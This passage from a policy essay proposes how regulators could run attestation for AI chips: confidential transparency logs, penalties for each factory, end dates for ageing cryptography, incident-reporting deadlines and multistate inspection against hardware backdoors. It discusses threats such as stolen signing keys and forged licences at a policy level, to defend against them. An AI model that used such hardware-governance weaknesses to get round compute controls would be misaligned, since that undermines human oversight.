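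The log should not name the chips' owners. A regulator could keep that information in a separate, confidential register, so that a leak of the log would not reveal how many processors a particular company or military agency had. Some tracking would still be possible, because a cloud customer who had checked a chip once would have its certificate and could recognise the chip later.

This secrecy also makes outside checking harder. Anyone could read the web's logs, which is how outsiders found the certificates that CrossCert and Fina should never have issued. If a chip log held only hashes, the public could confirm that it had not changed but could not look for false entries. Giving the full data to auditors from several governments would be a reasonable compromise, particularly if they did not all depend on the same chipmaker.

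### Penalties for one product or one factory

A chip's key may be fixed for life, but a regulator could still limit what it refuses:

| What the regulator refuses | When this would fit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker's next product | Poor management or late reports | Does nothing about chips in use |
| All chips logged after a set date | Repeated failures | Buyers may have no other supplier |
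| One factory's certificates | A leak or bribery at that factory | Hurts owners who did not choose where their chips were made |
| Remote checks of the affected chips, which would need physical inspection | A stolen high-level key | Costs more and reveals less about the firmware |

A log would make it much easier to refuse one factory's certificates. Suppose a thief copies a factory's signing key on 10 March and the chipmaker finds out in June. Without a log, the regulator would have to doubt every certificate signed with that key, because the thief could backdate false ones. If the certificates were logged, it could keep accepting those logged before 10 March and inspect only the chips certified later. Inspecting 20,000 processors at $300 each would cost $6 million. The regulator should charge this to the chipmaker, since otherwise most of the penalty would fall on the chips' owners.

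Inspectors could also make later remote checks possible by disconnecting a processor from the network, having it sign a nonce, and recording its public key on the regulator's own list. Because the regulator would keep this list outside the chip, the method would work even for security chips that accept only NVIDIA's certificates.

This would repair a false or doubtful certificate but not a stolen device key. If the factory had kept a copy of the private key, inspectors would be endorsing a key that somebody else could use, so the chip would need a new one. The Open Compute Project's draft specification for device identities describes devices whose key pair changes when an input used to derive it changes. If a chip cannot change its key, inspectors would have to keep physically inspecting the chip for as long as the regulator needed to monitor it.

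### End dates for ageing cryptography

A chipmaker's endorsements can become worthless even if it does everything properly. Hopper processors sign their reports with elliptic-curve keys. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one, and an ordinary server could then use it to sign reports as if it were the chip.

In December 2026, the NSA, which protects US government communications, reported that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use (NSA, 2026). It told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also urged faster adoption.

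The officials did not say that anyone had broken current encryption. Three American agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Outside experts also saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

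Chips need attention early because they are hard to change. The NSA warned that hardware roots of trust, the built-in components on which a device's other security checks depend, may be impossible to update after purchase, and that owners may have to replace the hardware. Keenan Skelly, the head of Divergent Labs, says in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) that owners cannot patch devices whose cryptography was set at the factory, and that few organisations have budgeted for replacements.

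The United States has already set deadlines for moving its own systems to quantum-resistant algorithms. New purchases for national security systems must use them from 1 January 2027, and federal agencies must complete the wider transition by 2030 instead of 2035. A processor bought in late 2026 and kept for five years would still be in use after the 2030 deadline.

A regulator could set similar dates for attestation. It would first stop admitting products that rely only on the old algorithms, then require occasional inspections of older chips alongside remote checks, and finally stop accepting reports from those chips. If it announced the dates several years ahead, most owners could meet them by replacing chips on their normal schedule.

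Some older chips might be able to switch to post-quantum keys through new firmware, which would generate a key and sign its public half with the old key. If the regulator logged that signature before the old algorithm became unsafe, it could reject forgeries made later. Estonia's timestamps protected old documents in much the same way. But the chip's permanent startup code would still check firmware with the old algorithm. An attacker who broke that algorithm could load false firmware and steal the new key, so the switch would only delay the need for new hardware.

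The new algorithms may need replacing as well. Otto reports that Anthropic has become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards over the long run, though it has found no practical way to break them. A regulator should therefore ask for chips that can change algorithms more than once. The same applies to chips designed for AI governance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to build thousands of small off-switches into a processor, each checking licences using elliptic-curve circuits and public keys in permanent memory. Anyone who broke that algorithm could forge licences, and no update could stop them.

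### Incident reports and deadlines

From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties may not cover a mishandled factory key that nobody has yet misused.

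A root program should explicitly require the chipmaker to report a leaked or missing signing key, a certificate with no matching chip, duplicate device keys, or a wrong reference value, whether or not anyone had been harmed. A workable timetable, borrowed from the EU and the web, would require a confidential warning within 24 hours, a full report within 14 days, and publication after a repair or after 90 days, whichever came first. The delay before publication would be longer than for most CA incidents because owners cannot replace processors quickly.

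The chipmaker should send its warning directly to every regulator that relies on the chips. In 2017, Estonia depended on its card supplier to pass on Infineon's warning, and it received official notice about six months after Infineon had told its clients. Regulators should also punish hiding a fault much more severely than the fault itself, as browsers did with DigiNotar.

### When several states rely on one maker

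If several states used attestation to check one another's compliance with an AI agreement, some would rely on chips made by companies in a rival country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that one party might put a backdoor into the hardware to extract private keys.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a separate security processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to verify or limit how the chip is used. The design would be open source so that every party could audit it, and a group of states could control the rules the processor enforces.

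Inspectors would have to take some chips apart, because an open design does not prove that the factory followed it. Examining one chip might be enough to expose a backdoor present in all of them, if the examination could detect it. An alteration made to only some chips is harder to find. If 1% of a batch had an altered circuit, inspectors would need to examine about 300 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. At $35,000 per chip, destroying them would cost $10.5 million. If the share were 0.2%, they would need about 1,500 chips, worth $52.5 million.

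These designs are also years away. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance and finds that those most useful for verifying treaties are the least mature. Ansari cites one estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips. Ansari also lists broader threats to governing AI through its hardware, including more efficient algorithms, training spread across many sites, and states' concerns about sovereignty. Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as with the seals and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

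States would also need a way to settle disputes about a chipmaker. Ansari summarises a proposal by Belfield for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, alongside an agreement on secure chips. The voting threshold for sanctions would be hard to set in any such body. Suppose five states, including the maker's own, rely on its chips, and refusing its endorsements takes four votes. The maker's home government would need only one ally to block a refusal. If three votes were enough, three rivals could shut out sound chips for commercial or military advantage.

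Browser makers avoid this problem because each maintains its own root store, although they share a database and read the same incident reports. States could do the same. A joint team of inspectors would establish what had happened at the factory and give every member the evidence, and each state would then decide which chipmakers' endorsements to accept. A state that refused a chipmaker's endorsements could stay in the agreement and demand physical inspections of the other side's data centres until the dispute ended, which would give the other side a reason to let investigators into the factory.
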